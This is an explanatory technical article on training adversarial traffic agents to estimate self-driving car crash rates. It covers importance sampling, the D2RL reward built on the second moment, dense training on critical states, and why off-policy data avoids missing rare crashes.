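# On-policy and off-policy training of adversarial traffic agents for measuring crash rates

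## Estimating a rare crash rate with adversarial traffic

Adversarial traffic agents are simulated drivers that engineers train to provoke crashes with a self-driving car, mainly to measure how often the car would crash in ordinary traffic. Those crashes are so rare that a realistic simulation has to run for a very long time to record enough of them. Adversarial agents cause many more crashes, and a correction from probability theory converts their crash count into a rate for ordinary traffic. The data for training an agent can come from its own driving (on-policy training) or from a separate driver, usually one whose behavior stays fixed (off-policy training). This choice affects whether the measured crash rate is correct.

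The car under test shares the simulated road with background vehicles, the road users that interact with it. Testers usually treat the car as a black box, recording what it does in a traffic situation without examining its software. The background vehicles make up a naturalistic driving environment if their manoeuvres follow probabilities taken from recorded driving. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, built such an environment for highways from recordings made in two University of Michigan programmes. They sorted the recordings into six situations, such as free driving, car following and cutting in, and counted how often human drivers in a given state chose each of 33 manoeuvres: 31 levels of acceleration and a lane change to either side. Every background vehicle in the simulation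 draws a manoeuvre from those frequencies once a second.

Each test is one episode, for instance 400 metres of driving, and ends early if the car under test crashes. Here $x$ denotes everything that happens in an episode, $s(k)$ the positions and speeds of all vehicles at step $k$, and $u(k)$ the manoeuvres that the background vehicles make at that step. In the naturalistic environment, each episode has probability $P(x)$. The crash rate $\mu$ is the probability that the car crashes in one episode of this ordinary traffic.

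Everything that follows takes $P$ as given, but $P$ can be wrong. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2023) describes a roundabout where the simulated gaps between vehicles differ from the real ones. This mismatch makes simulated collisions too rare, so the car looks safer than it is. Better sampling can't correct this error, because the sampling methods estimate the crash rate under $P$.

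### Why plain simulation is slow

The obvious method is to run $n$ episodes of ordinary traffic, count the crashes and divide by $n$. Each episode is a coin toss with probability $\mu$ of a crash, so the estimate has variance $\mu(1-\mu)/n$. Its standard error relative to the rate itself is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\mu}{n\mu}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\mu}},$$

or one over the square root of the expected number of crashes. A relative error of 10% therefore takes about 100 crashes. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, a set of lecture slides, gives the same rule as $n \approx 100/\mu$. At a crash rate of 1 in 100,000 ($10^{-5}$), that means ten million tests.

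Crash rates are so small that the error in an estimate has to be measured relative to the rate itself. If the rate is 0.00001, an error of 0.0001 is ten times the rate. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) bases its sample-size requirement on the principle that an estimate is only meaningful if its error is small compared with the crash rate.

Testers commonly track precision with the relative half-width, which is half the width of the confidence interval divided by the estimate. Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, who define it with the true rate in the denominator, derive how many plain tests it takes to get below a threshold $\beta$:

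$$n \ge \frac{z^2}{\beta^2}\cdot\frac{1-\mu}{\mu},$$

where $z$ is 1.645 for a 90% confidence interval. A common threshold is 0.3, which works out at roughly $30/\mu$ tests. It is a fairly loose standard, equivalent to a relative standard error of 18%, and it is still expensive. Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, the 2023 paper that introduced dense deep reinforcement learning (D2RL), measured a natural crash rate of $1.58 \times 10^{-7}$ per 400-metre test for one of their simulated cars. The formula then asks for 190 million tests, which is also the figure they report.

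### Importance sampling

Importance sampling gets round the shortage of crashes by drawing the episodes from a different distribution $q$, in which crashes are more common. Each crash then counts for less than one. How much less depends on its weight, the ratio of the episode's probability in ordinary traffic to its probability under $q$:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(x_i)\,W(x_i), \qquad W(x) = \frac{P(x)}{q(x)} = \prod_{k}\frac{P(u(k)\mid s(k))}{q(u(k)\mid s(k))}.$$

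Here $I(x)$ is 1 if the episode ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. If a background vehicle cuts in with probability 0.5 where a human driver would do so with probability 0.001, that manoeuvre multiplies the weight by 0.002.

An episode's probability is a product over time steps, so its weight is too. The starting positions and the reactions of the car under test have the same probability in the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel, leaving only the manoeuvre probabilities of the background vehicles. One can therefore compute the weight without knowing how the car under test makes its decisions.

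The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over infinitely many repetitions equals $\mu$, if $q(x)$ is positive for every crash episode that is possible under $P$. The expected value of $I(x)W(x)$ under $q$ is the sum of $I(x)\frac{P(x)}{q(x)}q(x)$ over all episodes that $q$ can produce. The $q(x)$ terms cancel, leaving the sum of $I(x)P(x)$, which is the crash rate. If $q$ gives some possible crash zero probability, that crash is missing from the sum, and the expected estimate is too low by the crash's probability under $P$.

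This condition is weak, because a $q$ that produces some crash once in a trillion episodes satisfies it, even though no tester will ever see that crash. The accuracy of an estimate from a realistic number of tests depends on the variance. For a single test, the variance is $J - \mu^2$, where the second moment $J$ is the expected value of $I(x)W(x)^2$ under $q$. Squaring makes $J$ sensitive to crashes with large weights, which are those that $q$ produces too rarely.

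The ideal $q$ produces only crashes, each in proportion to its natural probability: $q^*(x) = I(x)P(x)/\mu$. Every weight then equals $\mu$, so the variance is zero and a single test gives the exact answer. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) point out in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* that nobody can use $q^*$, because writing it down requires $\mu$, the number the tests are meant to find. In practice, the aim is to find a $q$ close to $q^*$.

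### Why long episodes with many vehicles make the weights unstable

In early work, Zhao and colleagues studied only one event, a human driver cutting in ahead of the automated car. They described each cut-in by the human driver's speed, the gap between the cars and the time to collision, all measured as the driver crossed the lane marking. After fitting distributions to recorded lane changes, they skewed them towards short gaps and short times to collision, and searched automatically for the best amount of skew. They estimated that one mile of this testing was equivalent to 2,000 to 20,000 miles of ordinary driving.

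O'Kelly and colleagues simulated a whole highway scene instead, with a car whose deep-learning software steered using rendered camera images. Their $q$ covered the parameters of the other drivers' neural-network models as well as the initial positions and speeds. To keep the arithmetic stable, they had to restrict the search and compute the weights on a logarithmic scale. Their method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain simulation. The two speed-ups can't be compared directly, because one is measured in miles of driving and the other in events per simulation, but the larger problem is harder, and the cause is known.

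That cause is the product in the weight. Every manoeuvre of every vehicle contributes a factor, and small mismatches multiply. Feng and colleagues quote a lower bound from structural reliability theory:

$$\text{variance} \ge \mu^2\left(e^{D} - 1\right),$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another, here taken from the ideal $q^*$ to the $q$ in use. $D$ adds up over vehicles and time steps, so the bound grows exponentially. Suppose each manoeuvre contributes a modest 0.1. Ten vehicles over fifteen steps make 150 manoeuvres, $D$ is 15, and the variance is at least 3.3 million times $\mu^2$. Plain simulation at a crash rate of $10^{-5}$ has a variance of only 100,000 times $\mu^2$. In this case importance sampling would be worse than doing nothing.

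Owen illustrates this remedy by estimating the probability that a software project with ten tasks of random length takes more than 70 days. He first made all ten tasks four times longer on average and ran 10,000 simulations. One simulation carried 43% of the total weight, and the whole set was equivalent to about five equally weighted simulations. He then lengthened only the four tasks on the critical path, where any delay holds up the entire project. With 200,000 simulations, he estimated the probability at $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$ with a standard error of about 1%, and the variance was some 1,200 times lower than that of plain simulation.

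### Altering only a few manoeuvres

The naturalistic and adversarial driving environment that Feng and colleagues built in 2021 applies the same idea to traffic. Most crashes involve one or two vehicles and last a few seconds, so most manoeuvres of most vehicles don't affect whether the car crashes. Those manoeuvres can stay natural, which gives them the same probability under $P$ and $q$, so they contribute a factor of exactly 1 to the weight. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2022) write this as $q(x) = q(x_c)\,P(x_{-c})$ in *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates*, where $x_c$ is the few critical manoeuvres and $x_{-c}$ is the rest.

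The environment identifies critical manoeuvres while the simulation is running. At every step, it scores each possible manoeuvre of each nearby vehicle by multiplying the probability that a human driver would make it in that state by the probability that it would end in a crash with the car under test. The crash probability depends on how the car will react, which the testers do not know. They therefore use a surrogate model, a simple stand-in for the car that consists here of standard formulas for car following and lane changing. Most vehicles score zero because none of their possible manoeuvres would lead to a crash. A state is critical if a background vehicle's next manoeuvre affects the chance of a crash. In a critical state, the environment selects the vehicle with the highest total score and leaves the others alone.

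With a fixed probability, the selected vehicle draws its manoeuvre from the natural frequencies; otherwise it draws in proportion to the scores. The natural draws keep $q$ positive wherever $P$ is positive, so the unbiasedness condition holds even if the surrogate model gives a dangerous manoeuvre a score of zero. They also limit how much bad scores can inflate the weight. If the probability of a natural draw is one half, as Feng and colleagues recommend, each altered manoeuvre multiplies the weight by at most 2. The limit is therefore 8 after three altered manoeuvres and about 1,000 after ten, which is one more reason to alter few of them.

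In simulation, Feng and colleagues altered 1.5% to 1.7% of the manoeuvres near the car, about six per mile. The number of tests needed to reach a relative half-width of 0.3 fell from 43.9 million to 87,400 for one simulated car and from 141 million to 23,200 for a second. These counts are noisy. When the researchers repeated the second car's tests ten times at each of three settings of the natural share, the averages ranged from 2,270 to 9,400, all well below 23,200. The speed-up for this car is clearly in the thousands, but the exact multiple is unreliable.

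The method's variance has a second component, which measures how much the supposedly irrelevant manoeuvres still affect crashes. This component grows if the scores select the wrong vehicle or moment. The method's efficiency therefore depends on the surrogate model, and Yang and colleagues name the gap between the surrogate and the real car as a weakness of the 2021 design. Another limit is that the scoring rule is hand-written.

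### Target policy and behaviour policy

D2RL (Feng et al., 2023) replaces part of that rule with a neural network. The hand-written score still selects the vehicle and its dangerous manoeuvre, and the network sets only the adversarial manoeuvre probability $\varepsilon$, the probability that the vehicle carries out the manoeuvre at that moment. Reinforcement learning trains the network by trying values of $\varepsilon$, computing a reward at the end of each episode, and shifting the network's output towards values that earned higher rewards.

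A policy assigns probabilities to manoeuvres in each traffic state, and training involves two policies. The target policy $\pi$ is the adversarial policy that engineers are training and will later use in the tests; its distribution over episodes is $q_\pi$. The behaviour policy controls the background vehicles while training data are collected; its distribution over episodes is $q_b$. Training is on-policy if the two policies are the same, so that $q_b = q_\pi$ and the distribution of the training data changes whenever the target policy does. Training is off-policy if the policies differ. D2RL trains off-policy with a fixed behaviour policy.

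Both schemes are somewhat less reliable than a hand-built $q$. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) criticizes learned importance sampling in general, arguing that the learning step is not guaranteed to converge and that the resulting estimates can have unbounded error. Even an unbiased estimate can have this problem, because unbiasedness only means that the average over infinitely many repetitions is correct.

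### Finding a crash and measuring a crash rate

People train adversarial traffic either to find failures or to estimate how probable failure is, and a policy that serves one purpose can fail at the other. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) separates finding any failure, or the most likely one, from estimating the probability of failure, and notes that acceptance and certification need the estimate. A search succeeds once it finds a crash, but Zhao and colleagues explain that a worst-case search is not enough for judging a car because it leaves out how often the worst case occurs. It therefore gives little information about risk on the road and may be an unfair way to compare two designs.

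*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) observes that estimating the crash rate well also uncovers failures, from which the most likely one can be picked. Finding a crash, however, reveals almost nothing about the rate. Search methods also tend to settle on a single failure and leave the rest of the space unexplored, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024).

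In 2023, Feng and colleagues trained agents to find crashes and agents to measure the crash rate. Their crash-seeking agent earned 20 points for any crash and nothing otherwise, so a crash that human traffic produces once in a million episodes earned the same reward as one that it produces once in a billion. If such an agent drifts towards one kind of crash, engineers see the same weakness repeatedly and miss others. In an agent that measures the crash rate, the same drift makes the estimate less accurate, because the neglected kinds of crash are part of the total.

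### An example with two kinds of crash

An example with made-up numbers illustrates the difference. Suppose the car under test can crash in only two ways. Type 1 crashes, say from a vehicle cutting in too closely, happen in ordinary traffic with probability $6 \times 10^{-6}$ per episode. Type 2 crashes, say from a vehicle ahead braking hard, happen with probability $4 \times 10^{-6}$. The crash rate is the sum, $10^{-5}$. To keep the arithmetic simple, all crashes of one type have the same weight.

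Three policies could drive the background vehicles. A fixed behaviour policy produces each type of crash in 1% of episodes. A target policy that has drifted towards type 1 produces it in 30% of episodes and type 2 in one episode in a million. The ideal policy produces a crash in every episode, with the two types in their natural proportion of 6 to 4.

| Traffic | Probability of type 1 | Probability of type 2 | Weight of a type 1 crash | Weight of a type 2 crash |
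|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 0.000006 | 0.000004 | 1 | 1 |
| Fixed behaviour policy | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0006 | 0.0004 |
| Drifted target policy | 0.3 | 0.000001 | 0.00002 | 4 |
| Ideal target policy | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |

Multiplying each probability by its weight and adding the two products gives 0.00001 in every row. For the drifted policy, the calculation is $0.3 \times 0.00002 + 0.000001 \times 4 = 0.00001$. This policy meets the condition for unbiasedness, but 40% of its expected estimate comes from a crash that it produces once in a million tests.

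## Training the agent on data from a separate behaviour policy

The drifted policy in this example is worse than having no adversarial traffic. Its second moment $J$ is $1.6 \times 10^{-5}$, compared with $10^{-5}$ for plain simulation, where every crash has weight 1. Rewarding only crashes doesn't prevent such drift, so Feng and colleagues train the D2RL agent to minimize $J$ instead.

### Turning the variance into a reward

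The second moment is an average over the episodes that the target policy produces. Writing $W_\pi = P/q_\pi$ for the weight under the target policy,

$$J=\mathbb{E}_{q_\pi}\left[I(x)\,W_\pi(x)^2\right]=\sum_x q_\pi(x)\,I(x)\,\frac{P(x)^2}{q_\pi(x)^2}=\sum_x I(x)\,P(x)\,W_\pi(x).$$

The last sum multiplies the natural probability of every possible crash by the weight that the crash would have in the tests. $J$ is therefore small if the crashes of ordinary traffic have small weights, which means that the tests produce them often.

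The training episodes come from $q_b$, however. Multiplying and dividing each term by $q_b(x)$ turns the sum into an average over those episodes:

$$J=\sum_x q_b(x)\,I(x)\,W_\pi(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{q_b(x)}=\mathbb{E}_{q_b}\left[I(x)\,W_\pi(x)\,W_b(x)\right],$$

where $W_b = P/q_b$ is the weight under the behaviour policy. The two weights do different jobs. $W_\pi$ measures how well the target policy covers a crash, and $W_b$ corrects for the behaviour policy producing crashes in unnatural proportions. The identity holds for any behaviour policy that gives a positive probability to every crash that is possible in ordinary traffic.

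Feng and colleagues take the reward for an episode directly from this expression:

$$r(x)=-I(x)\,W_\pi(x)\,W_b(x).$$

The agent receives a reward only at the end of each episode. The reward is zero if there was no crash, and minus the product of the episode's two weights if there was one. The average reward over many training episodes is $-J$. Since the crash rate $\mu$ doesn't depend on the policy, the policy with the highest average reward also has the lowest test variance.

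In the two-crash example, if the fixed behaviour policy collects the data and the drifted policy is the current target, the reward is $-0.00002 \times 0.0006 = -1.2 \times 10^{-8}$ for a type 1 crash and $-4 \times 0.0004 = -0.0016$ for a type 2 crash. Each type occurs in 1% of the training episodes, so the average reward is $-1.6 \times 10^{-5}$, which matches $-J$. Almost all of it comes from type 2 crashes. If training raises the target policy's probability of a type 2 crash from one in a million to one in a thousand, the weight falls from 4 to 0.004 and the penalty shrinks by the same factor of 1,000.

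A reward that is never positive and falls below zero only for crashes looks as though it would teach the agent to avoid them. With a fixed behaviour policy this can't happen, because the data contain the same crashes whatever the target policy is. Training can only change $W_\pi$. Differentiating $J$ with respect to the network's parameters $\theta$ shows the direction of the change:

$$-\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{q_b}\left[I(x)\,W_\pi(x)\,W_b(x)\,\nabla_\theta \log q_\pi(x)\right].$$

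Following this gradient makes the manoeuvres in each recorded crash more probable, especially for crashes with a large weight product. An agent that collects its own data can also earn zero by no longer causing the crashes, which is where on-policy training goes wrong.

### What the network controls

The network receives the positions and speeds of the car under test and the vehicles around it. It has three layers of 256 neurons and outputs only $\varepsilon$, which keeps the training time manageable. The score used to pick the vehicle and its dangerous manoeuvre is a criticality measure, which estimates the chance of a crash within a short time, such as one second.

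Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, give the ideal form of the 2021 rule, which drew manoeuvres in proportion to their scores. If $C(s,u)$ is the true probability of a crash after manoeuvre $u$ in state $s$, the optimal policy draws each manoeuvre with probability

$$\frac{P(u\mid s)\,C(s,u)}{V(s)}.$$

where the criticality $V(s)=\sum_u P(u\mid s)\,C(s,u)$ is the total score of all manoeuvres. Testers who knew $C$ could calculate this policy and skip the training. With only a surrogate model's estimates available, D2RL leaves the probability to the network.

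Let $p$ be the natural probability of the selected dangerous manoeuvre. The selected vehicle makes this manoeuvre with probability $\varepsilon$ and any other manoeuvre $u$ with probability

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{P(u\mid s)}{1-p}.$$

This renormalization keeps the other manoeuvres in their natural proportions, so the step multiplies the weight by $p/\varepsilon$ if the vehicle makes the dangerous manoeuvre and by $(1-p)/(1-\varepsilon)$ if it makes any other. The remaining vehicles drive naturally, so they contribute a factor of 1.

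The target policy's $\varepsilon$ can range from 0.001 to 0.999, so both outcomes stay possible at every critical moment, and every crash that natural traffic could produce keeps a positive probability. However, the limit on the weight is much looser than the factor of 2 per altered manoeuvre in the 2021 design. At $\varepsilon = 0.999$, an ordinary manoeuvre multiplies the weight by almost 1,000, and three in one episode multiply it by almost a billion. D2RL relies on training to avoid such values of $\varepsilon$ where they would do harm.

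The behaviour policy uses the same criticality measure to select the same vehicle and manoeuvre, but its $\varepsilon$ is fixed at 0.01. The vehicle therefore makes the selected manoeuvre 1% of the time and draws from the renormalized natural probabilities the other 99%. A dangerous manoeuvre that human drivers make once in 10,000 such moments becomes 100 times more common in the training data. Most of the traffic stays natural and also reaches situations that the measure would not have selected. The weights also stay moderate, because an ordinary manoeuvre at a critical moment multiplies $W_b$ by at most 1.01, and ten of them multiply it by at most 1.11.

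According to Feng and colleagues, the exact constant matters little, and values such as 0.05 and 0.1 also work. They chose a constant for practical reasons. They derive the best behaviour policy, but it changes with the target policy, and testers usually can't compute it.

### One critical step

Suppose the selected vehicle could cut in, and human drivers in this state do so with probability 0.0001. The target policy currently has $\varepsilon = 0.5$. If this is the only critical moment in the episode, the weights are as follows.

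| | Cut-in | Any other manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|
| Natural probability | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |
| Probability under the behaviour policy | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Probability under the target policy | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $W_b$ | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| $W_\pi$ | 0.0002 | 2.00 |
| Product of the weights | 0.000002 | 2.02 |

A crash after the cut-in earns $-0.000002$, and a crash after an ordinary manoeuvre earns $-2.02$, a penalty about a million times larger. The gap mostly reflects how often the target policy makes each manoeuvre compared with human drivers, not how dangerous the manoeuvres are. The policy makes the cut-in 5,000 times more often than they do, so it samples those crashes heavily. It makes ordinary manoeuvres only half as often, so each crash that follows one counts double in the tests.

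How far $\varepsilon$ should rise depends on how often each choice leads to a crash. Suppose the cut-in ends in a crash half the time, and an ordinary manoeuvre does so once in 100 million times, through some later event that no one steers. For episodes that reach this state, the second moment is

$$J(\varepsilon)\approx\frac{5\times10^{-9}}{\varepsilon}+\frac{10^{-8}}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

As $\varepsilon$ rises, the first term falls and the second grows. $J$ reaches its minimum of $2.9 \times 10^{-8}$ at $\varepsilon \approx 0.41$. It is about 17 times larger at the behaviour policy's value of 0.01 and about 34 times larger at 0.99.

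In the same example, learning $\varepsilon$ from the variance works better than taking it from the criticality formula. The cut-in accounts for 99.98% of the crash probability in this state, so the formula sets its probability to 0.9998. $J$ would then be $5 \times 10^{-5}$, no better than plain simulation. The formula is optimal if the policy also controls every later manoeuvre optimally. Here nothing controls the later events, so the rare crash after an ordinary manoeuvre would have a weight of about 5,000 in the estimate.

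### Rescaling and clipping

Rewards that differ by a factor of a million make a neural network hard to train, because one episode can produce an update that outweighs all the others. Feng and colleagues therefore rescale the reward and clip it to the interval from $-100$ to $100$. They write that the scaling constants can be set automatically during training, but they don't give the constants or the exact formula. The unscaled reward is never positive, so the upper limit of $+100$ suggests that the rescaling shifts the reward by a constant as well as scaling it.

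If the behaviour policy is fixed, adding the same constant to the reward of every crash doesn't change which target policy is best, because the average reward shifts by an amount that doesn't depend on the target policy. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number doesn't change the best policy either.

Clipping changes the objective. In the worked step, a scale that turns $-2.02$ into $-100$ turns the reward for the cut-in crash into $-0.0001$, which would hardly affect the network's training. A scale that turns the cut-in crash into $-1$ would turn the other crash into about minus one million, which clipping would cut to $-100$. The other crash would then count for about 10,000 times too little relative to the cut-in crash. Clipping therefore reduces the influence of the crashes that contribute most to the variance. Feng and colleagues call the unclipped reward theoretically consistent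 with the objective, but this description doesn't apply to the clipped reward.

The clipped reward still worked in the basic experiment, which used 400-metre tests on a two-lane highway. As the reward rose during training, the variance of the crash-rate estimate fell. The trained traffic caused a crash in 0.32% of tests, and reaching a relative half-width of 0.3 took an average of 91,000 tests instead of 190 million.

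### Training only on critical states

The reward depends on crashes, and even the behaviour policy causes few of them. In most of the data, vehicles drive without affecting the car under test. The method removes these data, which is why its name includes the word "dense".

Reinforcement learning of this kind estimates a gradient, the direction in which the network's parameters should change. At step $t$ the agent takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and the estimate is

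$$g_t=\hat R_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t),$$

where $\hat R_t$ is an unbiased estimate of the reward still to come. Now suppose that the expected reward is the same for every action, which is how Feng and colleagues define an uncritical state. The probabilities of the actions always add up to 1, so the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi$ over the actions is zero. Multiplying it by the same expected reward for every action leaves it at zero. An uncritical state therefore contributes nothing to the gradient on average, but in any finite batch of data it contributes noise.

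D2RL sets $g_t$ to zero in uncritical states. Theorem 1 of the 2023 paper has three parts and compares the resulting dense estimate with the usual one.

First, both estimates have the same mean, for the reason just given. Second, the dense estimate's variance is never larger than the usual estimate's, because the means are equal and replacing some of the terms with zeros can only reduce the average square. Third, the dense estimate's variance is at most $\rho$ times the usual estimate's, where $\rho$ is the share of states that are critical. If 1% of the steps are critical, the variance falls by at least 99%.

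The third part assumes that the squared size of $g_t$ is unrelated to whether the state is critical, so removing 99% of the steps removes 99% of the average squared size. Feng and colleagues defend this assumption for early training, when the network's policy and value estimates are still random and it cannot yet tell states apart. The assumption becomes less plausible as the network learns which states precede crashes, because the gradient terms in those states grow. If the critical 1% of steps came to account for half of the total squared size, dense training would only halve the average.

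All three parts also assume that the policy being trained generates the data. The argument about the mean applies to each state separately, so it should hold however often a different behaviour policy visits that state. But the theorem doesn't cover this case, and its factor $\rho$ refers to states visited under the target policy.

Removing states also helps the many algorithms that use bootstrapping, which means judging an action partly by the value that the network predicts for the next state. In ordinary traffic, the next state has usually never led to a crash, so its predicted value is still close to its random initial value. D2RL edits the Markov chain, the sequence of states in an episode, by deleting the uncritical states and linking each critical state to the next critical one. The final reward then passes back along this shorter chain. D2RL drops episodes that contain no critical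 states.

In one recorded crash, for example, a vehicle on the right cut in ahead of the car under test and forced it to brake. A vehicle behind it changed lanes 2.8 seconds later, which led to a crash. The simulation makes a decision every tenth of a second, so 28 uncritical steps separated the two manoeuvres. In the edited chain the manoeuvres are adjacent, so the algorithm can credit the first with its part in the crash.

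When the car is a black box, no one can check whether a state meets the exact definition of uncritical, so in practice D2RL relies on the criticality measure. Feng and colleagues require only that the selected states include all the truly critical ones. Selecting too many states adds some noise. Missing a critical state is more serious because it removes informative data, and it can happen where the surrogate model differs from the real car.

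The proportion of steps that D2RL discards hardly depends on the length of the test. On a three-lane highway, it discarded 99.7% of the steps in 400-metre tests and 99.8% in 25-kilometre tests. But the share of episodes it discarded entirely fell from 92% to 9%, because a long drive nearly always includes at least one critical moment.

### The corner-case experiment

Feng and colleagues tested dense training separately on the simpler task of causing crashes, where every crash earns the same reward and no weights are involved. The network controlled the eight background vehicles closest to the car on a three-lane highway. Each vehicle had 33 possible manoeuvres at every 0.1-second step, which gives 1.4 trillion combinations per step.

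Two agents learned with the same algorithm, one from all the data and the other only from critical states. Restricting the data to critical states removed 80.5% of the episodes entirely and 99.3% of all steps. The agent with the full data made no progress during training. The other learned to raise the crash rate, and some of its crashes involved several vehicles acting together. In one, a vehicle cut in ahead of the car while a second changed lanes behind it and a third accelerated, surrounding it.

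Feng and colleagues infer from Theorem 1 that dense training removed around 99.3% of the gradient's variance. This figure is the measured share of discarded steps, and it equals the reduction in variance only under the theorem's assumption. The learning curves are more direct evidence, and they show a large difference between the two agents. However, the comparison varied only the selection of data, so it supports discarding uncritical states but does not test whether a separate behaviour policy helps.

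### An on-policy algorithm with off-policy data

Both agents and the agents that measure the crash rate learned with proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO is normally on-policy. It collects a batch of data with the current policy, makes a few small updates and then discards the batch. To keep the updates small, it divides the probability of each recorded action under the new policy by its probability under the policy that collected the data, and it stops rewarding changes once this ratio moves too far from 1. In the worked step, the target policy makes the cut-in 50 times more often than the behaviour policy, which puts the ratio far outside the usual range.

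The sign of the reward causes another difficulty. PPO treats the reward as a fixed number and makes actions less likely if they led to a worse result than expected. If the recorded manoeuvre counted as the action, a crash with a reward of $-2.02$ would make the manoeuvres before it less likely, whereas the gradient of $J$ requires them to become more likely.

The article doesn't explain how Feng and colleagues dealt with either difficulty. It says they used version 1.2.0 of the RLlib library and 500 processor cores, each of which collected 120 steps per iteration, for a total of 60,000. It also mentions a resampling mechanism that reused the collected data for several training steps, but it gives no correction for the difference between the two policies. The implementation details would have to come from the paper's supplement or the group's released code, so this part of the method and the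 exact form of the rescaled reward remain unconfirmed.

One reading fits the published description and removes both difficulties. The article lists $\varepsilon$ as the agent's action, with values between 0.001 and 0.999. The algorithm could therefore take an episode that the behaviour policy has already driven, have the network output an $\varepsilon$ at each critical state, and calculate $W_\pi$ from these outputs and the recorded manoeuvres. If the record shows an ordinary manoeuvre followed by a crash, an output of 0.5 earns a reward of $-2.02$ and an output of 0.1 earns $-1.12$, so PPO would learn to lower $\varepsilon$. If it shows a cut-in followed by a crash, the same two outputs earn $-0.000002$ and $-0.00001$, so PPO would learn to raise $\varepsilon$. Both changes lower $J$. PPO would be on-policy with respect to $\varepsilon$, because the current network always generates it, while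 the traffic data would remain off-policy. This reading is inferred from the action space and the reward, and the article doesn't state it explicitly.

Related work by some of the same researchers uses algorithms designed to accept data from other policies. *Corner Case Generation and Analysis for Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) trained crash-seeking traffic with a deep Q-network, which can learn each manoeuvre's expected reward from another policy's driving. Yang and colleagues (2024) apply dense training to a table of crash probabilities, with one entry for each combination of state and manoeuvre. They start each training episode in a critical state and can let the background vehicles choose manoeuvres uniformly at random. Each update averages the table's entries for the next state using the natural manoeuvre probabilities. The behaviour policy determines which entries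 the algorithm updates, but the algorithm still learns crash probabilities for ordinary traffic, so it needs no weights to correct them.

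## What goes wrong when the agent collects its own training data

In principle, an agent that collects its own data should learn the right thing. If $q_b = q_\pi$, the two weights in the reward are the same, so a crash earns $-W_\pi^2$ and the average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{q_\pi}\left[-I(x)\,W_\pi(x)^2\right]=-J.$$

This is the objective that the off-policy reward was built to reach, and here it needs no correction for a second policy.

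If the averages were exact, on-policy training would correct even the drifted policy in the two-crash example. A kind of crash with natural probability $P$ and probability $q$ under the target policy contributes $P^2/q$ to $J$. A small increase in $q$ therefore lowers $J$ by the increase times the squared weight, $P^2/q^2$. The squared weight is 16 for a type 2 crash and $4 \times 10^{-10}$ for a type 1 crash, so the gradient towards type 2 crashes is 40 billion times as strong.

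Feng and colleagues nevertheless write that on-policy training breaks the consistency between the reward and the variance. The reward's definition doesn't cause this, so the problem must come from how training uses the reward. They suggest that the training data can lack some crashes, and give a short example. They also suggest, without a derivation, that the policy can learn to hide crashes that are hard to evaluate. Two further causes, which the article doesn't discuss, follow from the form of the reward and from standard theory. Rescaling might give the agent a bonus for each crash, and a standard training algorithm might follow the gradient in the wrong direction.

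The identity above holds only if the target policy gives every natural crash a positive probability. As $q$ approaches zero, a crash's contribution $P^2/q$ grows without limit, but when $q$ is exactly zero, the crash drops out of the average. D2RL's limits on $\varepsilon$ rule out exact zeros, but a very rare crash is usually missing from a finite batch of episodes, just as an impossible one would be.

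### Crashes that are missing from the data

In most reinforcement learning, an agent can measure its performance from its own data. *Policy Gradient with Active Importance Sampling* (Papini, Manganini and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard problem, in which the objective is the average reward over the episodes that the current policy produces, so episodes it never produces contribute nothing. Using data from another policy is riskier in that setting, because the behaviour policy must be able to take every action that the target policy might take.

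The second moment $J$ adds up the crashes of ordinary traffic, each multiplied by its weight under the target policy. The crashes that the target policy rarely produces can therefore contribute the most to $J$, but on-policy data contain few of them.

Feng and colleagues conclude that if the target policy misses an action that could lead to a likely crash, on-policy training will never find that crash. This is strictly true only if the action has probability zero, which the limits on $\varepsilon$ prevent, but the limits still allow very small probabilities. If a crash requires two manoeuvres that the policy makes with probability 0.001 each, it happens in at most one episode in a million, which is the drifted policy's probability of a type 2 crash.

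Suppose each training batch contains 10,000 episodes. This is a plausible size for D2RL, whose batches of 60,000 steps would hold 10,000 episodes if each had six critical steps. The table compares a batch collected by the drifted policy with one collected by the fixed behaviour policy.

| Batch of 10,000 episodes | Drifted target policy | Fixed behaviour policy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected type 1 crashes | 3,000 | 100 |
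| Expected type 2 crashes | 0.01 | 100 |
| Chance of no type 2 crash | 99% | practically zero |
| Typical estimate of the target policy's $J$ | $1.2 \times 10^{-10}$ | $1.6 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| True value of the target policy's $J$ | $1.6 \times 10^{-5}$ | $1.6 \times 10^{-5}$ |

In 99 out of 100 on-policy batches, the estimate of $J$ is about 130,000 times too small. The remaining batch usually contains a single type 2 crash with a squared weight of 16, which raises the estimate to 0.0016, or 100 times too high. The on-policy estimates average to the correct value over all batches. With the fixed behaviour policy, every batch gives an estimate with a standard error of about 10%.

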